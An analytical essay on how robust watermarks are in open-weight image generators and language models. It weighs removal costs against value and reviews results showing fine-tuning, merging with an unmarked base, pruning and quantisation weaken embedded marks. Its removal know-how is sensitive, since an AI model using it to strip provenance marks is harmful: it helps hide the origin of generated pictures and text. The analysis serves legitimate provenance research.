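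An owner can accept all this and still find a watermark useful, as long as removal isn't worth the trouble. An attacker has reason to remove the message only if

R + Q < min(V, A),

where R is the cost of removal, Q is the value of any quality lost, V is what unmarked pictures are worth to the attacker, and A is the total cost of using a different, unmarked model instead, including any loss of quality.

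Zhang and colleagues themselves consider weak watermarks useful against people who make little effort to remove them, and for keeping generated material out of training sets. For someone making a joke picture, V is close to zero, so even an hour's work would be too much. A political campaign or a business that sells pictures would spend far more on removal.

The effort needed to remove a watermark, R, appears to be low at present. Feng and colleagues trained AquaLoRA's message encoder and extractor for 40 hours on one workstation graphics card, then trained the LoRA for another 15 hours, or about 30,000 steps. The style training that erased the message took 200 steps, less than 1% as many, although steps in the two experiments may not be equally large. Christ and colleagues proved the reverse for their watermark, which takes a much larger change to remove than to embed.

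An attacker also incurs R only once per model. If one skilled person removes the message and shares the result, everyone else can download an unmarked copy. An owner who relies on R to discourage removal therefore has to deter the most capable and motivated recipient, not the average one. Giving each recipient a different message could help trace whoever leaked the model, but only if the leaked copy still contains the message.

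### Is the message bound to what the model can do?

Raising Q is the other way to deter removal. Feng and colleagues argue that a message in the denoising network does this. They expect disrupting the watermark to make the pictures significantly worse, because the network contains what the model has learned.

This doesn't follow, because the message can be in an essential part of the model without being essential to how that part works. The main evidence is the cartoon-style model that lost both its style and its message when it was fine-tuned on ordinary photographs. But that fine-tuning would probably weaken a cartoon style whether or not the model had a watermark.

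A control experiment could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning an unmarked copy of the same model on the same photographs. If its style faded just as quickly, the photographs would explain the fading, not the loss of the message. Feng and colleagues report no such comparison. A more demanding test would fine-tune the marked model on pictures in its own style, so that the training would not push it away from that style. If the message disappeared while the style remained, the two would not be bound together.

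Passing both tests would show only that these particular attempts to remove the watermark had failed. A later attempt might succeed, as happened with Stable Signature.

A language-model experiment has the same problem as the cartoon test. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) put their watermark in a model's output layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of words. To test how hard that layer is to replace, they reset it and trained a new one. After training on 800 million tokens, or word fragments, perplexity was 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. Perplexity is lower when another model can predict the text more easily, so this shows that the layer is hard to replace. But when they fine-tuned the marked model instead, the watermark gradually faded, so an attacker doesn't have to replace the layer.

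To tie a watermark to a model's main abilities, the model would probably have to learn them together, so that no unmarked version of equal quality ever existed. Marking the training images of a new generator comes closer to this than adding a message after training. It still wouldn't guarantee that the two are tied, because the network could learn the message separately from everything else.

### What open-weight language models show

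Researchers have tested in-model watermarks for language models against some changes that nobody has tried on image generators. Gloaguen and colleagues evaluated the methods available in early 2025 against quantisation, pruning, merging and fine-tuning. Most methods survived some of these changes, but none survived all of them.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) later improved one of these methods, which makes small, secret random changes to some of the weights. MarkTune then trains the model to write text in which the owner's test detects those changes more easily. The table shows the share of 200-token texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

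| Change to the marked model | Texts detected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 5.04 |
| Pruning 20% of weights | 84% | 5.49 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 75% | 5.27 |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 58% | 5.18 |

Merging did the most damage to the watermark and the least to the text. The detection rates imply that it reduced the average detection score by about 40%.

This result is the most relevant to images, where this kind of merge appears to be untested. An equal merge also halves the watermark in an image model, so a substantial loss is likely there too. Gloaguen and colleagues consider such a merge harsher than normal practice, because people who merge language models usually combine versions that all descend from the marked release. For Stable Diffusion, however, the unmarked base model and thousands of its descendants are already public, so merging with an unmarked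 relative is ordinary.

MarkTune's drop under quantisation is less likely to carry over. Bakshi and colleagues found almost no loss in OpenStamp or three earlier text watermarks with 8-bit or even 4-bit weights, and Shi and colleagues found almost none in their image generator at 4 bits. The drop therefore seems specific to MarkTune or to that test.

The detection rates don't transfer to images either. Longer texts provide more evidence, and MarkTune's detection rate rose from 41% at 50 tokens to 99% at 400, whereas a single image provides one reading of a fixed message. These text watermarks also show only whether the model wrote the text, and a false positive rate of 1% is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million standard in most image tests.

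OpenStamp's results on fine-tuning suggest testing fine-tuned image generators on prompts both inside and outside the subject of the new training. After 2,500 steps of further training on web text, OpenStamp was easier to detect than the three earlier methods, though all four had faded. Bakshi and colleagues also trained marked models to follow instructions, a common change after release. They still detected OpenStamp in all news-style texts but in only 70% of answers to instructions. Detection of one earlier method fell to 9% on the answers but stayed at 95% on news. Part of the gap may come from the answers themselves, since some questions leave little choice of wording. But a watermark may also fade mainly in the kind of output that the new training covers. If so, a generator fine-tuned on anime might still watermark its landscapes, and a test that used only anime prompts would miss this.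 AquaLoRA adds the same pattern to every picture, so its message may instead fade in all of them at once.

Training a new model on the marked model's output is even harder to resist. Zhao, Wu and Block know of no in-model text watermark that survives when someone trains a new model from scratch on marked text. Only some image watermarks survive this kind of training.

### When an unmarked model is just as good

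If a free, unmarked model makes equally good pictures, A is close to zero and there is no reason to remove a watermark, because anyone who wants unmarked pictures can use that model. Gloaguen and colleagues make the same point about commercial text services, whose watermarks people can avoid by switching to an open model of similar quality.

When an unmarked model of similar quality is available, a watermark can still label pictures by people who don't mind the label or don't know about it. Anyone who wants to avoid the watermark can use the unmarked model instead, however robust the watermark is. This is currently the case for general-purpose pictures, because the popular open-weight generators appear to be unmarked. A single developer can't change this by marking a new model unless it is clearly better than the unmarked ones, and then only until someone releases an unmarked model that is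 as good.

Customised models are different because there may be no substitute for a particular artist's style or character. An attacker who wants that style has to use the marked model, so there is a real chance of detecting misuse through the watermark. The lack of alternatives also gives the attacker a reason to put effort into removing the watermark.
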